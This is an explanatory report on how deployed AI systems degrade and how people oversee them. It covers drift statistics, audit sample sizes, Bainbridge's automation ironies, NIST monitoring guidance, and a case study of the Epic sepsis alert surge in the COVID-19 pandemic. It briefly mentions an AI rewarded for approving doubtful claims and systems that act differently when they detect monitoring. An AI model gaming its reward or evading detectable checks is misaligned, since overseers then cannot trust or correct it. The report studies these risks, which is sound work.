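# Human oversight of deployed AI: how well people detect drift, misalignment and loss of quality

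## How deployed AI gets worse, and why people are asked to watch it

Human oversight of AI means that people watch an AI system in use and have the knowledge and authority to correct its output, override it or stop it. Hospitals, banks and software firms depend on it, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Oversight is needed because testing before release shows only how a system performs under the test conditions. After release, the system is used with new people, new rules and new versions of the software around it, and its performance can fall. Engineers call this model drift, whatever the cause.

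The provider of an AI system is the organisation that develops it and places it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. These are often different organisations, so the people who understand the model seldom work with the people who see it in daily use. The overseer is the person the deployer assigns to watch the system. Some overseers are domain experts, who know the task itself, such as medicine, lending or programming, and others have training in how AI systems fail. Whether either group can do the job depends a good deal on what has gone wrong.

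### Four ways for a system to get worse

Suppose a company uses an AI system to approve or refuse employees' expense claims. The company opens an office in Osaka, and receipts begin to arrive in Japanese and in yen. The rules for a valid claim have not changed, but the system now receives inputs unlike those its developers built it on. This is data shift, which statisticians also call covariate shift.

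Now suppose the company cuts its hotel limit from 200 euros a night to 150. A receipt for 180 euros looks the same as it did last month, but the right decision has changed from approval to refusal. This change in how inputs relate to the right answer is called concept drift.

A system can be misaligned even if nothing in the world has changed. Suppose the developers trained it on satisfaction ratings from the employees who filed the claims. Employees like approvals, so the system learned to approve doubtful claims, and it may be very good at finding grounds to approve them. Its behaviour serves a goal that developers and users did not intend, and may have done so since the first day.

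Quality loss is more ordinary. The provider ships a faulty update, and the software now passes only the first page of each scanned receipt to the model. The live service gets worse even though the company, its rules and its receipts haven't changed.

Data shift and concept drift have an exact description. Write x for the input (the receipt) and y for the right answer (approve or refuse). The joint distribution P(x,y) gives the probability of each combination of receipt and right answer, and it splits into two factors:

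P(x,y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x) is how often each kind of receipt turns up, and P(y|x) is the probability that each answer is right for a given receipt. Data shift changes only P(x), as when the Osaka office opens. Concept drift changes P(y|x). For example, when the hotel limit falls, the probability that approval is right for a 180-euro room drops from nearly one to nearly zero, even if employees keep booking the same rooms. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that estimates what students know, describes concept drift as perhaps the hardest kind of shift to adapt to, because P(y|x) is what such software estimates.

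Data shift harms models less directly. It would not harm a model that had learned P(y|x) perfectly for every possible receipt. But real models learn this relationship well only where they had plenty of examples, so a shift towards unfamiliar inputs may make their predictions much worse or have no effect.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a further pattern in clinical AI, label shift, in which the frequency of the right answers changes but each condition still looks the same. The paper's example is flu season. Patients with flu have the same symptoms in January as in July, but there are more of them. By Bayes' rule, P(y|x) = P(x|y)P(y)/P(x), so a given cough is more likely to mean flu in January. Coughs are also more common then, so both P(y|x) and P(x) have changed.

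The terminology is also inconsistent. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution. *CaDrift* (2026), which presents a generator of artificial drifting data, calls data shift "virtual" concept drift. A deployer whose vendor promises concept drift detection should therefore ask which factor the product monitors. A product that monitors only the inputs would miss the change in the hotel limit.

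The speed of drift also matters. *CaDrift* distinguishes abrupt drift, which happens in a single step, from gradual drift, in which old and new patterns coexist for a while, and incremental drift, in which the pattern changes slightly at every step. Drift can also recur, for example with the seasons. The new hotel limit is an abrupt change, and the company presumably announced it. If hotel prices instead rise slowly until an honest traveller can no longer find a room for 150 euros, nothing looks wrong on any particular day.

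### What software can check by itself

Post-deployment monitoring, meaning any measurement of an AI system after it has gone into use, usually starts with the inputs, because they are available immediately. Dolin and colleagues treat the task as a two-sample hypothesis test. The monitor takes one sample of inputs from before release and one from now, and tests the hypothesis that both come from the same distribution. It computes a statistic that measures the difference between the samples and raises an alarm if the statistic passes a critical value. For a single number, such as the amount of a claim, the monitor can use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, whose statistic is the widest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions.

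Such tests are attractive because their error rates are explicit. A Type I error is a false alarm, and a Type II error is a real change that the test misses. A designer can accept more of one to reduce the other. Dolin and colleagues contrast this with common practice in medicine, where clinicians occasionally check average performance by hand. They cite a review in which only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

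A test on inputs has an obvious blind spot, since it says nothing about P(y|x). To catch concept drift, or any fall in accuracy, software needs ground truth: the correct answer or real outcome against which to check each output. Sometimes ground truth arrives promptly and costs nothing. A forecast of tomorrow's rain gets its answer tomorrow, and the error rate is then a matter of counting. Dolin and colleagues write the test for this case as a comparison of performance M before and after release, with an alarm when

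M(before) − M(after) > τ

where τ (tau) is the largest drop that the deployer will tolerate. No person need be involved until the alarm goes off.

The correct answer is often unavailable when a model's decisions need to be checked. A bank may wait years to learn whether a loan was sound, and by then the model has made thousands more decisions. Dolin and colleagues note that ground truth in medicine is "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Without it, a domain expert can still read the file and give a provisional answer.

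Acting on a system's correct predictions can also make its record misleading. If a model warns that a lift motor is about to fail and a mechanic replaces it, the failure never happens and the log shows what looks like a false alarm. The model therefore appears to perform worse when mechanics respond more diligently. Lending records have a similar gap, because applicants the bank rejects never get the chance to repay or default. Software that compares predictions with outcomes cannot correct for this, but a mechanic can take the old motor apart to check whether it was failing.

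A detected change may not matter, because with enough data a test will find even a trivial difference statistically significant. A harmful change can also barely change the average. If 2% of claims come from Osaka and the system starts getting every one of them wrong, the company's overall error rate rises by at most two percentage points. Dolin and colleagues raise the same concern about groups of patients. Their formula does not settle whether a change matters, because the user has to choose τ, which requires knowing how serious an error is.

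None of this justifies leaving the job to people. Dolin and colleagues object, it seems rightly, that patients may already have been harmed by the time clinicians notice a decline. Their proposal covers only predictive models, not systems that write free text, where there is often no single correct answer to test against. For both kinds of system, a deployer who wants ground truth soon will probably have to pay experts to produce it.

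### How many cases a reviewer has to read

Deployers usually get ground truth from an audit. They draw a random sample of the system's outputs, and a reviewer decides which are wrong. Suppose the expense system's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%. How many claims must the reviewer read to detect the change?

The answer depends on how much error the deployer will accept in the audit itself. Take a one-sided test at the 5% level, which raises a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed, and ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of an alarm when the rate really has doubled. The corresponding values of the normal distribution are 1.645 and 0.842. With p₀ for the old error rate and p₁ for the new one, the normal approximation gives the sample size

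n = [ (1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

Putting in 0.05 and 0.10 gives (0.3585 + 0.2526) / 0.05 = 12.22, and the square of that is a little over 149. So about 150 claims suffice. The old rate would produce seven or eight errors in that sample and the new rate 15, and the test raises the alarm at 12. (Normal approximations are rough for counts this small, and an exact calculation asks for somewhat more cases.)

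That figure assumes a reviewer who catches every error. Suppose the reviewer catches only half of them and never marks a correct output as wrong. The audit then records a rise from 2.5% to 5%. The same formula gives (0.2568 + 0.1835) / 0.025 = 17.61, whose square is about 310, so the reviewer must read 311 claims. The sample roughly doubles because the test counts only caught errors and still needs about 15 of them. At 20 claims a week, the audit takes nearly sixteen weeks instead of seven and a half, and the system makes twice as many mistakes as it used to throughout that time.

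The calculation for the weaker reviewer assumes that the reviewer was equally weak when the company measured the old error rate. But the reviewer may have become worse since then. If the true error rate rises from 5% to 10% while the reviewer goes from catching every error to catching half, the audit measures 5% both times. The two declines cancel, so no sample size will reveal the problem. A deployer can guard against this by mixing known errors into the outputs under review and counting how many the reviewer finds, but this requires someone who is still good enough to prepare them.

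### What effective oversight requires

An organisation can appoint an overseer and hold regular audits yet learn nothing. A definition of oversight should exclude such cases, or at least not count them as effective. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers such a definition. Its framework came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law at Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer science. The paper defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Under this framework, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

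Oversight can reduce harm in several ways, some more ambitious than others. The least ambitious is a handover, in which the person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is more ambitious, and its success depends on whether the errors are detectable, the overseer can identify them, and the available intervention works. The most ambitious is what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, in which person and machine together do better than either would alone.

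The expense system shows how each condition can fail on its own. If the overseer sees only the system's summary of a receipt, a missing second page leaves no visible trace. If the overseer sees the receipt but cannot read Japanese, they cannot recognise an error in the text. If they spot the error after payment and cannot recover the money, they have not prevented the loss. These failures also compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of errors leave a visible trace, that the overseer recognises half of those, and that 80% of interventions succeed. The arrangement then stops 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36% of errors, although only one of the three figures looks bad.

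Gaube and colleagues also spread oversight over several layers, which they illustrate with an AI tool that scans images of the head for bleeding. A radiologist corrects wrong results for individual patients in real time. At the systemic layer, someone such as a clinical safety officer or a developer watches aggregate results over days or weeks and may call for retraining. A compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. Detecting drift is mostly a job for the systemic layer, because one wrong scan doesn't establish a trend. But the aggregate figures depend on radiologists recording and reporting what they correct.

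In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) distinguish between overseers who are domain experts and those who are oversight experts, trained to detect AI failures. They adopt four requirements from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: an overseer must have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise a risk, be in command of their faculties (not exhausted or drunk), and be motivated to do the job properly.

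Workshops run by Faas and colleagues suggest that this last requirement is more than a formality. They asked groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes to review 82 graded answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this both ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were small, with four groups of three, and explored what overseers experience and need. They still give a fair picture of what happens when an organisation asks an expert to check a large amount of machine output.

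### Bainbridge's argument

The most influential criticism of this arrangement comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which argues that automation takes away the practice its supervisors need. Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the machinery and take over if it failed.

Bainbridge argued that taking over from an automated system requires skill, and that skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing around the target. After a long spell of only monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong with the plant, which calls for more skill than usual. Knowledge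 fades too, since people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge thought that working knowledge of a process grows only through use and feedback, which classroom teaching would not replace. She reported a concern that the automated systems of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills.

Bainbridge argues that operators cannot be relied on to simply watch and call for help. She cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system breaks. Operators are also asked to judge whether the computer is doing its job well, which Bainbridge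 calls "an impossible task" because the designers installed the computer to do that job better than the operators can.

The paper is short, and it argues from earlier studies and a few anecdotes without measuring any decline itself. Its point about vigilance applies best to AI where errors are rare and the overseer has little else to do, so it applies less to a doctor who reads every scan alongside the machine. The impossible task becomes possible wherever checking an answer is easier than producing it, or wherever the truth comes out later. The argument about practice applies to AI almost unchanged. Losing unaided ability after relying on automation is now called deskilling, and researchers have since looked for it among doctors who perform colonoscopies.

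Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she recommended training them in general strategies. She advised against adding artificial computer failures to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting the system. This is a reason to tell reviewers when an audit contains planted errors. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the largest investment in operator training, and a company that buys automation to save on skilled staff is unlikely to have budgeted for that.

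However, skill is of little use to an overseer who defers to the machine anyway. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, including one's own judgement, and researchers have tested for it in experiments with physicians. In the audit example, it would lower the share of errors that the reviewer catches, even if the reviewer's knowledge stayed the same. Employers can make it worse with productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI output, as Gaube and colleagues point out. Overcorrection can also hurt performance. Bainbridge describes a study in which a system performed worse with computer assistance, because the operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

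### Oversight within risk management

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives general guidance on managing AI risks in its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Most of the provisions on oversight appear in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023). Under "govern", an organisation defines who is responsible for overseeing its AI systems. Under "map", it sets out and assesses its oversight processes and the proficiency of the people who operate the system. "Measure" covers monitoring in production, with domain experts helping to confirm that the system still performs as intended, and regular assessments that involve people other than its front-line developers. "Manage" calls for someone with a clear responsibility to override or deactivate a system whose results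 depart from its intended use. The core presents these as outcomes to aim for and gives no sample sizes, no tolerable drop in accuracy and no test of an overseer's competence.

NIST is also revising the framework. According to the agency, the White House told it in the AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The provision on oversight roles sits under a heading about workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, so at least the text around it will probably change.

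A later NIST document, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), deals with monitoring directly. It draws on three workshops with practitioners in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It sorts the findings into six categories of monitoring, which the expense system can illustrate.

| Category | What it asks | In the expense system |
|---|---|---|
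| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Does it apply the current hotel limit? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Do claims get stuck when a server fails? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and is its output good? | Can a clerk see why it refused a claim? |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Can an employee get a forged receipt past it? |
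| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Does it keep the records that tax law requires? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do low-paid staff give up claiming what they are owed? |

Drift falls under functionality, and quality loss under functionality or operations. Misalignment has no row of its own, but Rao and colleagues discuss sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they already believe, under human factors, and deceptive behaviour under security. On deception, they cite work suggesting that some systems may behave differently when they detect monitoring. That would undermine any check the system can detect. A random audit of ordinary past outputs is less exposed, because nothing marked those outputs for review when the system produced them.

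Rao and colleagues mainly found that people across the field agree on the need for monitoring and that validated methods for doing it are "nascent". Practitioners said they lacked trusted standards, good ground truth, and reliable ways to detect drift or decide how large a deviation should trigger a response. They also found it hard to hire qualified experts and to expand human monitoring as fast as the systems spread. This testimony comes from people who chose to attend workshops, so it cannot show how many deployers monitor badly, but it does show that specialists were still asking rather basic questions. One participant was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly, and others wanted to know who should be doing the monitoring.

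## A hospital sepsis alert during the COVID-19 pandemic

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. It is hard to recognise in its first hours, when treatment helps most, so many hospitals use software to watch for it. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to about half of US hospitals, released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2020, their wards filled with patients who had COVID-19, a disease that did not appear in the records Epic had used to build the model.

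The first version of the model is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each fact about the patient (x) by a fixed weight (b), adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

The facts include age, vital signs, laboratory results and medication. Epic estimated the weights using data from past patients, with a penalty on large weights so that the model would depend less on chance patterns. The software recalculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher at the University of Michigan, explains in the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is the percentage chance of sepsis within the next six hours. Michigan's hospital sent an alert when the score reached 6.

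Because its weights are fixed, the model treats a high temperature the same way whether a patient has a viral or a bacterial infection. This did little harm while fever in a hospital patient was a reasonable sign of bacterial infection, but COVID-19 also causes fever. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) write in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the pandemic fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis. Hospitals also cancelled planned operations, which removed many of their healthier patients. The change in what fever indicates is concept drift, and the change in the mix of patients is data shift, though Finlayson and colleagues call both "dataset shift".

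### More alerts from fewer patients

Wong, Cao and colleagues counted the alerts at hospitals in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020 for *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021). They used a threshold of 6 at every hospital, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals' timelines by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

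| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, alerts per day rose by 43%, and the share of patients generating alerts more than doubled. One week after the first case, that share was already rising, but the number of alerts per day was slightly lower than before because patient numbers were falling. A hospital that tracked only the number of alerts would have had no warning that week.

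Some of the rise in the share came from the fall in the number of patients. If none of the 3,525 patients who disappeared from the count would have set off an alert, the remaining 6,634 would have produced the same 953 alerts, or 14%. The fall in patient numbers could therefore explain a rise from 9% to 14% at most. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients with higher scores than the patients before them.

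Those patients may in fact have been at higher risk of sepsis. In an invented example, the model used to flag nine patients on a ward of 100 and was right about three. It now flags 21. If seven of them have sepsis, the alerts are as reliable as before and more patients have sepsis. If only three have it, the share of correct alerts has fallen from a third to a seventh. The alert log looks the same in both cases, so the only way to tell them apart is to check what happened to the patients. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not evaluate accuracy, which they list as a limitation of their study.

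Indirect evidence suggests that accuracy may have fallen. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model performed worse at centres with more sepsis and more patients with several illnesses, and the pandemic made many hospitals more like those centres. But this evidence comes from comparing different hospitals rather than following one hospital over time.

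*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) reports on models that researchers trained on the records of two German hospitals and then tested on later years. Sepsis alerts did not surge during the pandemic, and the models ranked patients by risk as well as before, although the match between predicted and actual risk did shift. Training on local records may have helped. The mix of patients may also have changed less at these hospitals, a community hospital and a heart and diabetes centre, than at a large American hospital.

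The number of alerts was a problem for the staff on duty whether or not the alerts were correct. Each alert was a request to check on a patient, and more than a quarter of patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. Wong, Cao and colleagues add that hospitals had designed their responses to sepsis alerts for bacterial infection, so even a correct alert might have led staff to follow the wrong routine.

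### How Michigan switched it off

Nurses at Michigan Medicine, the university's hospital system, were the first to notice and report that alerts had risen to levels that Singh describes as "untenable". The hospital's standing committee in charge of clinical AI, which Singh chaired, switched the alerts off in April 2020, between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

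The nurses saw the problem and the committee had the power to act on it, so the arrangement worked because the nurses' reports reached the committee. The nurses reported that the alerts were a burden, and the committee treated that as reason enough to stop them, without requiring proof that the model had become less accurate. This seems the right decision, given that staff were overstretched and had no quick way to check thousands of alerts, but it depended on the committee being willing to act before it knew the cause.

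The two papers differ in how confidently they explain the increase in alerts. In July 2021, Finlayson and colleagues called the alerts "spurious" and attributed them to changes in the patient population. In November, Wong, Cao and colleagues wrote only that the increase could have resulted from dataset shift. Singh was an author of both papers. The later wording fits the evidence better, since nobody had shown what share of the extra alerts was false. Finlayson and colleagues also say that the committee decommissioned the model, but the shutdown was temporary. Michigan was again using the original version for live alerts before it moved to a new one in 2024.

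### What clinicians can look for

Finlayson and colleagues wrote their letter for clinicians who have to recognise such a failure without training in statistics. They mainly advise clinicians to take note when a model's predictions disagree with their own clinical judgement. They also want clinicians to ask regularly whether anything about their practice is unusual or has recently changed. Their checklist groups the possible changes under technology, population and setting, and behaviour.

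| What has changed | An example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment or tests | A more sensitive blood test for heart damage alters what a positive result means | Check the outputs, then retrain or adjust the model |
| Record software | A routine update alters how the system defines a variable | Trace the cause and correct the link to the model, or retrain |
| Patients | A city hospital takes over rural practices | Check accuracy for each group and retrain on broader data |
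| Standard treatment | Statins make older predictions of heart disease unreliable | Retrain on data from after the change |
| Payment rules | Hospitals record more sepsis when it pays better than other causes of death | Retrain or adjust |
| Disease | A new epidemic arrives | Switch the model off for a time, or retrain |

Some of these changes are hard for ward staff to guess. In their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson and colleagues describe a model for predicting intensive care deaths whose performance suddenly dropped when the hospital switched to new data management software that recorded identical measurements slightly differently. A melanoma detector's specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly clears, differed by up to 40% depending on whether the skin had surgical marker on it. A dermatologist might think of the marker,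 but a doctor may never hear about a software change that the IT department knows about in advance.

The letter therefore divides the work between clinicians and a governance committee. Clinicians report predictions that no longer make sense and changes in their patients or routines. The committee monitors the statistics, collects notice of planned changes from other departments, and makes reporting easy. It should also tell clinicians that it has received their reports and, where appropriate, acted on them. A nurse who hears nothing back is probably less likely to report the next problem.

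The checklist is sensible, but the letter contains no evidence that clinicians who use it catch more failures. In a later experiment, physicians failed to notice that an AI was getting worse. The surge at Michigan was very easy to notice because it interrupted people at work many times a day, during an event that everyone knew was abnormal.

### A weakness that no surge revealed

The same model had a more serious fault at the same hospital, and it predated the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, covers 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. An external validation is a test of a model by people other than its developer, on patients the developer did not use. The published totals are enough to fill in the whole table of results:

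| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model raised an alert for 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other two-thirds. Of its 6,971 alerts, those 843 were correct, a positive predictive value of 12%, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Sepsis occurred in about 7% of all hospital stays, so an alert was a little less than twice as likely to be right as a random pick.

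Both figures depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would normally make alerts more reliable but miss even more cases. The area under the curve (AUC) takes every possible threshold into account. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Michigan's researchers found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, by Jercich, reports that Epic disputed the study, objecting that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold. That is a fair objection to the 12% figure but not to the AUC, which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

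The model performed poorly from the start rather than drifting. All the data came from before COVID-19, and the problem was how Epic had built the model. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, and some of its inputs were signs that doctors already suspected it. Michigan researchers later tested it using only data from before a patient's first tests or treatment, and its accuracy was no better than a coin toss (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024).

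People who worked with the model every day could easily miss a fault like this. A missed case produces no alert, and a doctor who has just diagnosed sepsis unaided has little reason to check whether the software had flagged the patient. The false alarms were visible, but they had been frequent since the model was introduced, so there was no change to prompt questions. Comparing alerts from one month to the next would not have revealed the fault if the model was equally weak in both. To find it, somebody had to define sepsis independently, identify the patients who had had it, and compare that list with the model's scores.

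The validation also gives a rough idea of what Michigan lost by switching the alerts off. In ten and a half months, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Alerts might therefore have helped about four patients a week, but there would also have been well over a hundred false alarms a week.

### The current version

These figures are for the first version. Epic released a second in 2022, which replaces the single weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each corrects errors of the earlier ones. How much a fever counts can now depend on the rest of the patient's record. Each health system can also tune the model on its own past patients.

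Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, including Michigan, and compared it with the original, which was still running silently. The new version did better at every site. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. With thresholds set at each site so that each version caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the original's.

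The new version still raises many false alarms. If an alert counts as correct only when sepsis follows within 12 hours, staff must handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case. The new version also cannot give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then, who made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Catching 60% of the remaining 70% means catching about 42% of all cases. The researchers did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

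The old figures are still relevant. Epic reported that in August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version, while 95, with 731 hospitals, were using the second. Recent papers can also describe old software. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined earlier validations and found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. An Epic spokesperson replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of those studies had tested first-generation models.

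### Local validation and a committee that can stop the tool

The four health systems in the 2026 study needed very different thresholds to catch 60% of cases, such as a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could easily flood its wards with alerts or miss most of its sepsis cases. Wong, Currey and colleagues advise every hospital to validate the model on its own patients. As an easy first step, Finlayson and colleagues suggest running the model without showing clinicians its scores, then comparing the scores with patients' outcomes.

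The choice of measure also matters. *AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, gives the example of a model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Its AUC met the usual standard, but when an oversight committee asked how often the model's high-risk flags were right, it learned that most were wrong. The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, and when the outcome is rare, a model can rank patients well even if most of its alerts are wrong.

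Validation would have exposed the weakness of the first version, but it could not have prepared Michigan for April 2020. The hospital needed a group with the authority to switch the tool off at once. Wong, Cao and colleagues write that any health system using AI in clinical care has a responsibility to be able to assess and disable alerts rapidly. The group also needs people to tell it when something is wrong, and at Michigan those people were already on the wards.

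### Writing down what experts expect

Experts often know which events would make a model's predictions worse, but the engineer on call when an alarm goes off may not. In *Expert Monitoring*, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2024) propose recording that knowledge in a form software can use. Their example is an online shop with a model that predicts which customers will leave. If the shop advertises to young people, its customers get younger and the model still works. If a competitor does the same, the shop's young customers may become dissatisfied, and the model's predictions go wrong. A test on the inputs would raise an alarm in both cases, but a marketing manager could probably tell which one requires action.

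In the proposal, engineers interview such people and write down each event as a scenario. The record says how the inputs would change, how certain the expert is, how severe and how lasting the effect on the model would be, and optionally what to do. When the monitor later detects a change in the inputs, it compares the scenarios by Bayes' rule:

P(M|D) ∝ P(M) P(D|M)

P(M) is how likely the expert thinks scenario M is, and P(D|M) is the probability of the observed data D if M is happening. The Bayes factor is P(D|M) divided by the probability of the same data under normal conditions, and it measures how strongly the data favour M over normal conditions.

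A hospital could have used this for epidemics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15% of inpatients normally have a fever, and that an infectious disease specialist expects 35% in a respiratory epidemic. One morning 30 patients out of 100 are feverish. If each patient counts as independent, the Bayes factor is

(0.35/0.15)³⁰ × (0.65/0.85)⁷⁰ ≈ 765

which is overwhelming support for the epidemic. With 25 feverish patients it would be only 2.9, below the threshold of 5 that Leest and colleagues used in their simulations. (Their method also allows for the expert's uncertainty about the 35%, which this calculation leaves out.) The engineer on call would then see the specialist's note that fever is no longer a good sign of bacterial infection, and the advice to pause the alert.

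Leest and colleagues have tested the matching only on simulated scenarios. It worked best when the experts' estimates were accurate and confident, but could still work with poor estimates if the experts had said they were unsure. They leave open whether experts can describe such events in enough detail and whether engineers would find the result useful. The method also requires someone to have thought of the event beforehand. Someone could reasonably have written a general scenario for a respiratory epidemic in 2019, but it is less clear that anyone would have done so.

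### How many hospitals can do this

Most US hospitals now use predictive AI, but monitoring has not kept up. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals and estimated that 70% used AI to predict the course of inpatients' illness or their risks, including sepsis. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, only 58.1% of US hospitals in a national sample monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those had no continuous detection of drift. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) reports that most hospitals evaluate their AI tools, but that the depth of evaluation varies.

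Shortages of money and staff explain much of this. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, drawing on the experience of a group of health care leaders, reports that most health systems have neither the people nor the funds for comprehensive monitoring. Most rely on manual audits and periodic reviews, since no ready-made product tracks performance continuously and breaks it down by patient group. Some organisations now make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each model, which is easier for a university hospital than for a small rural one. *Predictive AI adoption climbs as hospitals tighten governance* reports that larger, urban and system-affiliated hospitals were more likely to check accuracy on their own patients, and hospitals that do not check have to rely on the vendor's figures.

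## US banks: independent experts who must be able to challenge a model

Large American banks employ specialists to look for faults in models that other departments build and use. Bank regulators have asked for such checks for decades. The models help banks decide who gets a loan, detect fraud and estimate possible losses. The model behind the FICO credit score, for example, uses facts about a borrower to predict how likely they are to repay.

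The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. Its *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) described how to watch scoring models for signs of decline. In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve jointly issued guidance on all kinds of models, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). A third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted the guidance in 2017.

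On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text is 12 pages long, down from 21. It keeps the main ideas but leaves out several details that helped banks notice a failing model.

### Effective challenge

Both texts rely on "effective challenge". In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve defined it as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. They said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. In the 2026 version, the conditions are expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change.

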